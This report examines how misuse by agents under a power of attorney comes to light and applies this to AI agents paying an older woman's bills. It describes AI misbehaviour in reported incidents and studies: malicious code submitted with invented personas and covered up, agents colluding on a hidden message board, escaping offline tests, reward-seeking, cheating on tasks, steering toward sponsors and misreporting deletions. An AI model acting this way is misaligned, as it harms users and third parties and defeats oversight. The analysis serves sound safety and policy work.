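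The average loss was $83,600 when the suspect was a fiduciary, such as an agent under a power of attorney, and $17,000 when the suspect was a stranger. A few very large thefts raise both averages, but the medians, $33,800 and $8,500, also differ, by a factor of four. These figures exclude reports in which only part of the sum was a loss to the older person. Only about 7% of the sample, or some 74 reports, named a fiduciary, so the fiduciary average is probably based on a few dozen cases, and some of those suspects were guardians or trustees.

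Fiduciaries may take more because they can reach more of the victim's property. They may also have more time. The suspicious activity lasted 120 days on average, but 197 days when the suspect was a relative and 158 days when the victim had diminished capacity. Banks may also notice an agent only once the sums are large, because small payments by an agent look like routine expenses. If so, the average loss would overstate the typical one, and many smaller cases would be missing from the reports.

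A report to FinCEN may not reach anyone who can help the victim. FinCEN does not notify the police or regulators when a report arrives, and many police forces cannot search its database directly. In 28% of the sampled reports, the institution said it had also told a local, state or federal authority. The share was slightly more than half for banks and credit unions, and 1% for money-transfer and similar companies. Some institutions may have contacted an authority without mentioning it on the form.

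### How much misuse reaches the authorities

In 2017 financial institutions filed 63,500 reports of elder financial exploitation. The CFPB estimated that more than 3.5 million older adults were victims that year, so the reports would cover about 1.8% of cases:

**63,500 ÷ 3,500,000 ≈ 1.8%**

If institutions told another authority in a third of those cases, which is slightly more than the sample suggests, that leaves 0.6%.

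The two numbers in this calculation measure somewhat different things. The survey behind the estimate of victims covered only exploitation by relatives and caregivers, whereas most reports from money-transfer companies concerned scams by strangers. The victim knew the suspect in about two-thirds of reports from banks and credit unions and 2% of those from money-transfer companies. Applying those shares to the 2017 totals gives about 15,000 reports in which the victim knew the suspect, or 0.4% of the estimated cases. Both this percentage and the one from the original calculation could be well off, because estimates of how common exploitation is vary widely. A New York State study cited by the CFPB used a different method and estimated that agencies that serve victims learned of one in 44 cases of financial abuse, or 2.3%.

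These figures cover elder financial exploitation in general. Since 7% of the sampled reports named a fiduciary, about 4,400 reports may have done so in 2017, but nobody knows how many cases of misuse by agents there were to compare with that number.

Reporting has since increased. The number of reports was still about 62,000 in 2020, according to the CFPB's *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* (2021), which updates the earlier analysis. It rose to 155,415 in the year from June 2022 to June 2023, according to FinCEN's *Elder Financial Exploitation*. Part of the rise may be due to a FinCEN advisory, issued at the start of that period, that asked institutions to label such reports.

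About 80% of the newer reports concerned scams by strangers. The remaining 31,000 or so concerned theft by someone the victim knew and trusted, and would amount to about 0.9% of the 2017 estimate of victims. In nearly 40% of the thefts, the suspect was the victim's adult child. FinCEN warns that the split between scams and thefts may not reflect how often each happens, because theft by a trusted person is likely to go unreported. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists no later analysis of elder exploitation.

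### What discovery requires

An outsider can expose misuse only if it has a visible effect and the outsider who sees that effect knows what is normal for the principal. The outsider also needs a reason to act and somewhere to report. If each of these four conditions held in half of all cases, independently of the others, outsiders would expose one case in sixteen.

Much of what exposed agents in the English cases was visible neglect, above all unpaid fees. An agent who paid the care home on time and took a modest sum each month would have left few of these signs. New payment methods also remove some of the signs that people used to see. FinCEN notes that bank staff became suspicious when a customer seemed nervous or when her conversation with the person beside her was odd. Perpetrators increasingly avoid such encounters by using cash machines and digital transfers.

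Misuse can come to light when someone knows what is normal for the principal. In a composite example the CFPB based on common patterns, a daughter tells her mother's bank that her brother, who holds the power of attorney, is exploiting their mother. The bank finds card payments at casinos and liquor stores where the mother had never shopped. A teller also remembers that the mother has come in several times with her son to withdraw cash.

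Neither the daughter nor the bank could have established this alone. The daughter knew her mother and brother but could not see the account, while the bank had years of transactions but had apparently not questioned the recent ones. Even together, they might have missed the unequal gifts in Whitton's example, because many grandmothers give money to their grandchildren.

Someone who notices misuse also needs a reason to act on it. A care home pursues unpaid fees because it wants its money, and a sister may ask questions because she expects to inherit. These motives help the principal only while her interests coincide with theirs. If the agent pays off the arrears, the home has little reason to ask what else he has been doing. A neighbor who suspects something has nothing to gain by speaking up and may fear a quarrel.

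Professionals also hesitate to raise concerns. Keilitz and colleagues heard that lawyers in one state's public guardian office were cautious about asking a judge or another agency to make an agent account for the principal's money, because they feared complaints or sanctions. Some practitioners also worried that a public register of powers of attorney would discourage people from reporting concerns. Because a registered document looks official, people might assume that someone was checking the agent's transactions when nobody was.

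One Florida court runs an online service for reporting suspected abuse. If the victim already has a court-appointed guardian, the court's own monitor investigates immediately. If she has only a power of attorney, the court has no jurisdiction and passes the report to a state hotline. In England, the police were involved in five of the 34 Court of Protection cases, mostly after relatives had accused each other, but did not follow them up. Dalley and colleagues found that usually nothing further happened after the power was revoked and someone else was appointed.

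Going to court requires standing, the legal right to ask a judge to review the agent's conduct. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a 2006 model law for American states, gives standing to many people, including the principal's spouse, descendants and caregiver, and anyone else who shows sufficient interest in her welfare. A principal who still has capacity can have the case dismissed. When Whitton wrote in 2007, only 12 states had rules on standing, and two of those, Pennsylvania and Vermont, allowed only the principal or a government body to bring a case, so a worried niece would have had to persuade an official to bring one.

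In practice the four conditions tend to occur together. A daughter who visits every week may see the unpaid bill, know that her mother always paid on time, care enough to act and have the right to go to court. Whitton notes that victims are often isolated, and an isolated principal may have nobody who meets even one of these conditions. She thinks requiring agents to file accounts with a court would not help such a principal much either, because nobody close to the principal would be there to tell the court if the agent failed to file.

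## Who could notice a misbehaving AI agent

Suppose the 82-year-old woman's AI agent has renewed an overpriced insurance policy for the second year running. An outsider would discover this only under the same four conditions as with a human agent. The renewal must have a visible effect, and the outsider must know what is normal for her, have a reason to act and have somewhere to report it. Using software instead of a human agent changes what outsiders see and whom they can complain to.

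### Which warning signs remain

Some signs of financial trouble appear no matter who moved the money. *The cost of forgetting* (2022), a report on dementia and family finances by the radio station WESA, describes a woman whose first warning came when a grocery store declined her credit card, although she and her husband had a healthy account. An AI agent that overspent could also cause a card to be declined.

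But a drained account is a late sign. The Miami Herald's *A lifetime of savings lost* describes a 101-year-old retired nurse in Pennsylvania who was three or four months from being unable to pay for her assisted living after a caregiver allegedly took more than $230,000. Nerenberg (1996) points out that younger victims can rebuild their savings over time, but older people may never be able to.

Unpaid care-home fees helped to expose many of the English agents. Missed payments may be a less useful sign of abuse by an AI agent, because they suggest a malfunction more than disloyalty.

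Other signs depend on someone being physically present. InsuranceNewsNet's *My Great-Aunt Lost More Than Her Money To A Con Artist* describes a branch manager who phoned a customer's relative because the customer, who was 91 and showing signs of dementia, had come to the bank and "wasn't alone." KFF Health News describes another manager who took a customer into her office to talk, which stopped a scam before the customer lost anything. An AI agent never appears at a bank in person, and it has no standard of living that could suddenly improve and make relatives suspicious.

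| Sign | Human agent | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid bills | Often expose neglect or theft | Remain, but mostly reveal malfunctions |
| Drained account or declined card | Visible, often late | Remains, and just as late |
| New companion at the bank | Staff may notice | Disappears, unless a swindler brings the principal in |
| Agent's changed way of living | Relatives may notice | Disappears |
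| Payments at odd hours | May look suspicious | Mean little, since software works at night |
| Burst of payments | Limited by the agent's time | New: dozens can happen within a minute |
| Same error or same seller every time | Hard to tell from habit | New: software can repeat a choice exactly |

A computer can easily measure the new signs in the last two rows, but a visitor would find them hard to see. What counts as normal is also different for an AI agent. Forty orders in a minute would be alarming from a daughter, but might be routine for an AI agent that restocks the kitchen every Monday.

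### What relatives, banks and merchants could notice

Relatives know the principal best. The woman's son may remember that she wanted to cancel a magazine, which no bank could learn from her payments. But he would have to look at her bills to notice a problem, and he has less reason to look when an AI agent pays them. If he used to come on Sundays to help with the bills, he would have seen the insurance renewal on the table. Now he may talk about other things or come less often.

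Suspicion between siblings may also expose less misuse when the agent is an AI, because a sister who distrusts her brother may still trust a program that seems impartial. If she doubts the program, she may find it easier to accuse than a relative, unless her brother chose it and takes her question as criticism.

Even an attentive relative can miss financial abuse. In one family WESA reported on, a granddaughter held power of attorney and watched her grandmother's finances carefully, but another relative still allegedly took $54,000.

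A bank can compare a new transaction with years of earlier ones, but it may not know that software made the new one. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, acknowledges that identifying agents' transactions consistently may require further work. *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), an article on the trade news site PYMNTS, adds that merchants, card issuers and payment networks do not routinely tell one another what a consumer authorized an agent to do. Without that information, the woman's bank cannot easily learn whether she wanted the insurance policy.

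Noticing a problem can also create a legal risk for the bank. Gilfix and Gicqueau argue in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that a bank's recorded alerts and review decisions may affect later lawsuits over what it knew before it released a suspect payment. That gives a bank a reason to act on its alerts, but perhaps also to generate fewer of them. The duty to report suspicious transactions helps little here because it concerns suspected crimes, and choosing a bad insurance policy isn't one.

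Merchants see what the agent buys, but the bank often does not. A merchant that has served the woman for years might notice an order unlike her earlier ones. But a merchant that sells her an overpriced policy profits from the agent's mistake. Merchants have more reason to look for stolen cards, since they may have to refund those payments. Mastercard lists three questions that merchants face: whether an agent is legitimate, whether the consumer authorized the purchase, and whether the agent followed the consumer's instructions correctly. Only the third is close to a test of the agent's loyalty, and it is the hardest for a merchant to answer from an order.

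### Other AI agents, the provider and researchers

Another AI agent might deal with the woman's agent often enough to detect a pattern, but a seller's agent works for the seller, and agents that share a task may help each other misbehave. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, OpenAI's agents used one of the company's internal software tools as a message board for weeks, exchanging passwords and ways of breaking into systems. OpenAI deleted the board, and the agents rebuilt it another way. They were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, so this is weak evidence of how often shopping agents would cooperate in the same way, but it is a reason not to assume that one agent will report another unless someone has given it that job.

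The provider can see far more than any relative or bank if it stores what the agent read, wrote and did. It can look for bursts of payments and repeated errors, and compare them with the agent's usual behavior. But it may not know what is normal for this principal. The record may show that she asked for "good insurance" without showing that she had always bought the cheapest policy. The provider benefits from catching a fault before it becomes a scandal, but telling customers about it may lead to claims and bad publicity.

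Researchers can test an agent with an invented principal, whose preferences they know because they wrote them. They give the agent a task and check the result against those preferences. They also have a reason to publish failures, because finding them is their job. They learn from these tests how a model tends to behave, but they won't discover what it did in a real person's checking account.

### Where an outsider could take a suspicion

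A daughter who suspects her brother of abusing their mother's power of attorney can go to adult protective services or to a court. If she suspects her mother's AI agent, she would probably start with the bank or the agent's provider. The bank may ask whether her mother authorized the payment, and in a broad sense she did when she gave the agent access. The provider may refuse to discuss the account with anyone but its holder, which protects her mother's privacy but leaves the daughter without an answer.

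It may not be clear who is responsible, either. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents. The AP2 overview says existing payment systems cannot determine who is accountable for an incorrect payment. The candidates it lists include the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the card issuer, and each could refer the daughter to the next. Laws that give relatives standing to challenge an agent under a power of attorney may not help her, because it is unsettled whether a court would apply them to a program.

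### When software buys from software

McConvey (2026), in *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*, reports that both merchants and shoppers are getting new AI agents. Several companies, including Meta, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, are developing an open standard for how personal agents deal with businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). The woman's agent could then agree on a purchase with a seller's agent, and an automatic check could approve the payment, without any person reading the order.

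That removes the shop assistant who might ask why someone living alone needs a third freezer. A seller could program its software to ask the same question, but would be paying for a feature that reduces its sales.

Physical goods may still attract attention. WESA mentions people with cognitive decline whose homes fill with unopened boxes. A neighbor or delivery driver could notice those boxes even if software had handled the whole sale. Insurance, subscriptions and account fees don't require deliveries, so misuse involving them is more likely to stay hidden.

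AP2 allows the merchant and the payment companies to use AI when dealing with a shopping agent, but it requires them to verify each purchase with deterministic code, which gives the same result for the same input. A persuasive message from the other side's agent should therefore not be able to get a payment above the limit accepted, though the code can only enforce limits that somebody has written down.

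### How payment schemes identify an agent

Visa (2025) introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol to help merchants distinguish approved shopping agents from malicious bots. The agent adds a digital signature to its request, using a private key that only it should hold. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the merchant's system reconstructs the signed text from the request and checks the signature with the agent's matching public key. The check fails if someone has altered the request or signed it with another key. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, merchants compare the signature with Visa's registry of approved agents.

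The signed request shows that a trusted agent wants to look at or buy a product, and whether the consumer already has an account with the merchant. It can also include payment details. The request assures the merchant that the agent is genuine, much as a valid power of attorney assures a bank that the daughter at the counter is her parent's agent.

AP2 adds a record of what the user permitted. In the version that AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out, an agent can buy something while the user is absent. If the woman needs a refrigerator, the purchase could go like this:

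1. On a screen run by ordinary code, she approves "open mandates," signed records of her limits, such as a refrigerator for at most $900.
2. The agent chooses a model, and the merchant returns a signed statement of the order.
3. The agent signs "closed mandates" for that particular order and payment.
4. The merchant checks the order against her limits on goods, and the payment companies check it against her limits on payment.
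5. They return receipts, which can later serve as evidence in a dispute.

Suppose the agent pays $880 for a refrigerator that another shop sells for $650. The purchase passes every check, because the agent is genuine and the price is under the woman's $900 limit. The evidence would even help the seller in a dispute, since it would show that she had approved that limit.

The scheme also depends on her informed consent, and a valid signature cannot show whether she understood what was on the screen. The specification recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the agent could finish the task. That works better for a single purchase, such as a refrigerator, than for a standing instruction to keep the household running. For a standing instruction, someone would have to either keep asking her to renew her approval or give the agent broad limits that last for months.

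Privacy rules also restrict what outsiders can learn. Merchants see the mandate for the goods, payment companies see the one for the payment, and the agent must reveal only the limits relevant to each check. This keeps a shop from learning the woman's whole budget, but also from learning what is normal for her.

The threat model in AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every AI agent as a potential attacker and assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which someone plants text that an agent takes as an instruction. If such text leads the agent to make a poor purchase, the written limits cap the loss but do not alert anyone that the purchase was poor.

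Visa (2026) has published results that suggest how often this gap could matter. Its benchmark gave 22 AI models 15 shopping tasks, with three attempts at each. A model had to find out what the customer needed through conversation and then buy a suitable product, or buy nothing if none was suitable. The models failed 42.8% of attempts, and 54% of those failures still ended in a purchase. The share of all attempts that ended in a faulty purchase was therefore

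**42.8% × 54% ≈ 23%**

Visa also failed models that bought without learning enough about the customer's needs, so some of those purchases may have suited her by luck. The best models passed 82.2% of attempts. The benchmark does not yet cover checkout and payment, but a signature check would not have stopped these purchases if they were within the customer's limits.

### Where the schemes stand now

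Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The alliance is also taking on Verifiable Intent, a related scheme from Mastercard and Google for proving what a user approved. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, lists the questions that fraud systems, dispute processes and regulators need answered: what the user authorized, what the agent was allowed to do and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. A disloyal agent could pass all three checks by staying within what the user authorized.

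Few purchases involve AI agents so far. Visa had nearly 50 live AI partners in October 2026, but its chief executive expected volumes to stay "very small" through 2027 (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). Research that Mastercard cited in July put agents' share of online purchases worldwide at 0.4%. Visa expects automatic invoice payments between businesses to be among the first uses to catch on. In November it began working with more than 50 companies in the Asia-Pacific region to test, among other things, how to recognize trusted agents (FinWave Japan, 2026, *Visa、「Agentic Ready」第2段階を開始、AIエージェント決済の受け入れ整備を拡大*).

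EMVCo's draft framework proposes a shared record of what a consumer authorized an agent to buy, which would help payment companies see more than a single payment. They could consult the record and update it over time. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. If the first three orders cost $70 each, a fourth order of $100 breaks the limit, although the card is valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong. If the orders went to different shops, no shop could see the total. Payment companies could use the shared record to catch the fourth order, but not to notice an agent that spent $290 every month on food the consumer doesn't like.

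### Who noticed in five documented incidents

If the same four conditions determine whether an AI agent's misbehavior is discovered, most incidents that come to light should involve conspicuous behavior and a skilled organization with a reason to watch. The best-documented recent case fits this prediction. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

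According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

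AISI's own staff noticed the unsanctioned activity because data was leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert on July 28, but the activity had begun on July 25. A review of every run then found 19 unsanctioned actions, two of them from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Incident | Who noticed | How | How soon |
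|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 submits malicious code | AISI's security team; the maintainer also caught the code | Alert about Tor traffic; human review of the code | AISI: about three days after unsanctioned activity began |
| GPT-5.6 Sol takes two unsanctioned actions | AISI staff | Review of all runs | Apparently in the hours or days after the Tor alert |
| OpenAI's agents breach the AI platform Hugging Face | First observer unclear | OpenAI later described the agents' message board | Unclear; the agents had used the board for weeks |
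| Claude reaches the internet in four tests meant to be offline | First observer unclear | A later search of transcripts by Anthropic found the same four | Unclear |
| A Meta model exploits a weakness at another company | First observer unclear | Meta disclosed a testing error | Unclear |

AISI met all four conditions itself. It could see the traffic, knew it was unusual, was responsible for its own systems and had a procedure for declaring an incident. But the alert came from general security monitoring that nobody had designed to watch the agents. The maintainer met the conditions in a different way, because reviewing strangers' code is part of the job, whereas the woman has no equivalent reviewer for her insurance.

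These incidents are a weak test of the prediction. All of them arose from technology organizations testing their models' hacking abilities, and the agents threatened third parties who had good reason to defend themselves. Published incidents also include only those that somebody noticed, so the list could look the same even if AI agents were overpaying, undetected, on behalf of thousands of people.

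Searching stored records can reveal cases that nobody has noticed. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behavior. Anthropic scanned a large group of transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. That is fairly good evidence that Anthropic had not missed a similar break-in among those transcripts, but a search for break-ins would not find an agent that overpaid the woman's insurer.

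## Whether an AI agent has interests of its own to serve

An AI agent gains nothing by overpaying the 82-year-old woman's insurer. A human agent who arranged the same policy might be collecting a commission or repaying a favor. If misuse requires a motive, software without one should be safer than a relative, even when nobody checks its work.

### The case that the motive is missing

Many of the human agents who misused their authority had a use for the money. The Pennsylvania daughter gambled it. The English son who charged his mother £400 a day for visits thought of her estate as already his. An AI agent has no gambling habit, debts or family quarrels, will not inherit, and can't enjoy anything it might buy.

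*AI Agents and the Law* illustrates disloyalty with a principal who sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent buys them for $9,000, bills the principal for the full $10,000 and keeps the difference. An AI agent could submit the same false bill, but it could not keep the $1,000 for itself.

Routine activities theory predicts no offense here, however suitable the target, because there is no motivated offender. Suppose, for illustration, that human agents misuse 5% of durable powers of attorney and that greed, debt or family grievances cause four-fifths of this misuse. An AI agent with the same access but without those motives would then misuse only 1%.

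That estimate holds only if software brings no new causes of misuse. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on agency law and AI, describes the belief that AI agents are more loyal than humans as a common misconception. The paper accepts that models have no self-interest and don't "get tempted." But the companies that train a model, host it and build a product around it all shape what the agent does, so it has divided loyalties before the woman gives her first instruction. Some of this division is desirable, because an agent loyal only to its user would help with a fraud if the user asked. But a company can also use its influence to make money.

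### When the provider has a deal with the seller

*AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, then pays $450 because its provider has a deal with that seller. The user is still under budget and may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty, though here the gain goes to the AI agent's provider rather than to the agent itself.

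The user in this example paid about 6% too much:

**($450 − $425) ÷ $425 ≈ 5.9%**

If the woman's agent could have met her needs for $20,000 a year, paying 6% more each time would cost her about $1,200.

A provider's self-dealing would probably look different from a relative's. A daughter who needs money now may empty the account. A company that did so would lose the customer and might face a scandal, so it has more reason to take a little from each purchase for years. It would also have good reason to keep paying the care home on time, so that unpaid fees don't reveal the self-dealing.

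Language models will apparently serve an advertiser. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes a 2026 experiment by Wu and others in which 23 models recommended products. Most of the models favored sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. They even promoted payday loans when instructed to in the system prompt, which contains a company's standing instructions to the model. The models could do all this without lying outright, by leaving out options or framing the choice in a biased way.

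There is less evidence about how often companies give such instructions to agents that people use. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), discusses Amazon's "Buy for Me," an agent that buys from other retailers' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. Amazon made it part of a broader shopping agent in May 2026. The company has a reason to steer shoppers toward its own products and its advertisers, and it does not tell shoppers how the agent weighs these against alternatives. This is evidence of an incentive, but the brief reports no measurement of steering.

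Nothing currently requires providers to disclose such conflicts, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues. They also doubt that disclosure would be enough, because it only helps consumers who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to. The woman could not follow the disclosure, her son would not read it, and neither would see the $425 offer that the agent had passed over. A draft bill in the US Senate, the AI AGENT Act, would ban agents from enriching the provider's side at the user's expense. Some scholars would go further and make providers fiduciaries.

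A provider might turn down deals with sellers to attract customers who want a loyal agent. But this is profitable only if customers, or reviewers they trust, can tell a loyal agent from one that steers them.

### What training can add

A provider can also unintentionally give an agent something like an interest. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

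Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to expose reward-seeking. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which a grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders preferred honesty, and the other on documents that reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

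When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, the late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time, up from 40% for an earlier snapshot. When they said that the grader rewarded honesty, the rate fell from 24% to 9%. The gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on, and in each case the behavior moved toward what the grader was said to reward, against the company's leaders.

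In other tests, which used harmless differences in coding style, the model also increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers. Its behavior changed little over the run when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, so training had not simply made it easier to influence. But the tendency to side with the grader varied between tasks. The o3 model is also old, and safety training might have reduced the tendency.

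Pursuing a high score differs from wanting money, but it resembles a human agent's self-interest in that behavior comes to depend on who is judging. Højmark and colleagues argue that a model that pursues high scores is least reliable where oversight is absent or flawed. If nobody is grading, the model has no approval to aim for, and its behavior is hard to predict. If the grader makes mistakes, the model aims for what looks correct to the grader, even when it is wrong.

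The woman in effect grades the agent's work, and she makes mistakes because she can't tell whether her insurance is a good deal. An agent that had learned to produce signs of success could satisfy her completely and still waste her money. It might also do well in a provider's safety tests, because the grader in those tests could also mistake signs of success for success.

### Cheating on a task without stealing

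Researchers have begun to compare how often AI agents cheat, meaning that they pass a check without properly doing the work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures with those in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

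| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

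Small differences in the table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, but the uncertainty around that figure runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large for this uncertainty to explain. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

An agent that cheats leaves the principal with a task that only looks finished, whereas a thief takes her property. Suppose the woman's agent is told to get three quotes before it renews her insurance. It could make up the quotes and renew the old policy, causing her to overpay by $300 a year. A principal who checked might phone one of the insurers, find out within days and lose an afternoon. The woman, who does not check, would be $1,500 poorer after five years, just as if someone had stolen the money.

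Most household payments probably offer fewer openings for cheating than Gray Swan's scenarios, so the rates in the table are not forecasts for her checking account. But Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that small cheats are a sign of what a model would do when more is at stake. Some evidence supports this. According to Faisal, Anthropic found in August that models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Højmark and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had trained to cheat. Its behavior shifted 86 percentage points toward the grader's supposed preferences, compared with 33 for the original model.

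### Whether anything deters an AI agent

Cheong and colleagues argue that agency law uses agents' selfishness to keep them loyal, so an AI agent without self-interest has no selfish reason to steal, but the law also has one less way to keep it loyal.

*Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of a homeowner who tells a real estate agent to describe a cracked house as well maintained. A human agent may refuse for fear of losing a license or being sued. A model would write the description unless it had safeguards, in which case it would refuse because of a rule against helping with fraud in its training or instructions, rather than out of fear.

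Punishment was never a very strong deterrent for human agents whose principals could not check on them. Agencies in New York State learned of about one in 44 cases of elder financial abuse. If discovery always led to a $44,000 penalty, the expected penalty for each case would be $1,000, while the average loss in the bank reports that named a fiduciary was $83,600. Shame and the fear of prison add some deterrence, but an AI agent's immunity to punishment probably removes less protection from a principal who does not supervise it than from one who does.

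Unlike punishment, which comes after the harm, training can change an agent before it has access to anyone's account. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and the newer Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, which suggests that developers can reduce the rate, though the two models may differ in many ways. Højmark and colleagues are less confident, because correcting the bad behavior of a model that seeks approval may teach it only what graders reward in that setting. If the model correctly guesses what the grader wants, it gets full marks, so there is nothing to correct.

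A warning in the agent's instructions helps too, even though the agent has nothing to lose. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, and cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and warnings made four models cheat more. The warning may have worked mainly by making the rules clearer. The person setting up the woman's agent should therefore state what it must not do, but should not expect that to be enough.

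Catching one AI agent does not seem to deter others the way a conviction might deter people. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, some of which could see their teammates' submissions. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as having failed review. An agent that works alone for one household would not see such examples, so the finding matters mainly where agents share a record of their work.

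Holding the provider liable could work because the company has money and a reputation to lose and can change the agent. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) answers the objection that a mere tool cannot owe anyone loyalty by arguing that the companies that design and deploy it can. A court could make a provider hand over its referral fees and compensate the user.

Cheong and colleagues think the difficulty is proving who was responsible. One company may have trained the model, another may host it, and a third may have written the instructions that steered the woman toward a bad policy. Those companies would hold the evidence. Cheong and colleagues suggest holding companies liable for some kinds of harm without proof of fault, and making a company that controls the evidence prove its side of the case.

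*Agents Aren't Agents* warns that providers may respond to liability by protecting themselves instead of their users. They may discard logs, or ask users to approve actions afterward so that any harm seems to result from the user's own decision. The woman would probably approve whatever appeared on the screen. Providers can also use their terms of service to cap what they owe.

Liability seems best suited to cases like the $450 purchase, where a company chose to steer the agent and profited from it. It would also give providers a reason to reduce cheating, but they don't yet know how to reliably train agents not to cheat.

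### Whether AI agents can meet an agent's duties

Cheong and colleagues also argue that AI agents are not yet capable of meeting the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. Even an agent that feared prison could not disclose something it did not know. In one case they cite, an AI agent assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from a permanent file, but they were still in the record of the current session. Agents also struggle to predict how much computing a task will need. The amount one model used on the same coding task varied by a factor of up to 30 between runs.

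The duty of care is also hard to apply to AI agents. A court can compare a lawyer with other competent lawyers, but no profession has worked out what a careful AI agent would do. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) offers a partial standard for negotiation, called SovereignNegotiation-Bench. A program checks the record of each negotiation for loyalty, authority, confidentiality, candor and diligence. For example, it checks candor by looking at whether the agent misreports an offer to its principal, and diligence by looking at whether the agent escalates a complaint when a company refuses to concede.

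The benchmark has 1,764 scenarios, including refunds, medical bills and used goods. A simulated principal sets a limit and answers the agent's questions. In 30% of scenarios she tightens the limit partway through, and in 10% no acceptable deal exists, so the agent should walk away. The other side follows a script, so the benchmark can measure what each mistake costs.

In one negotiation, an internet company offered a customer a credit of $140, and the lowest she would accept was $145. Her agent asked for $165 but added that she would file a complaint if they could not agree on at least $145. The company settled for exactly $145. The agent kept to her limit, but it lost any chance of getting more by revealing that limit.

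Liu tested 17 models that anyone can run. They reached the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality in 6% to 75% of scenarios, depending on the model. A simple rule-based program did so in 92%, although its rules drew on knowledge of how Liu had built the scenarios. When Liu made the program's messages include one sentence revealing the principal's limit, its average gain fell from 70% of what was achievable to zero.

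The models made 13,755 deals, and 48% of them involved at least one breach. The best model's rate was 18%. Models that made more deals tended to be more faithful overall, but a completed deal was poor evidence that the agent had behaved properly in that case.

These results may make today's leading agents look worse than they are. Liu did not test the strongest commercial models, and ran the tested models with little or no extended reasoning. The scripted opponent also exploited every disclosure it detected, which AI negotiators often fail to do.

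The benchmark still provides clear evidence against the argument from self-interest, because it shows that a program with no interests can serve its principal badly. One of Liu's comparison programs accepts the first offer it receives, and in 99% of scenarios it accepted terms worse than the principal's limit.

### Telling disloyalty from honest error

That program was useless to its principal, but it would be odd to call it disloyal. In ordinary language, a disloyal agent sacrifices the principal's interests to serve someone or something else, such as a seller, its provider or a high score. An agent makes an honest error when it works toward what the principal wants and fails. Erickson points out that even a fiduciary may make honest mistakes, and nobody expects perfection from a parent.

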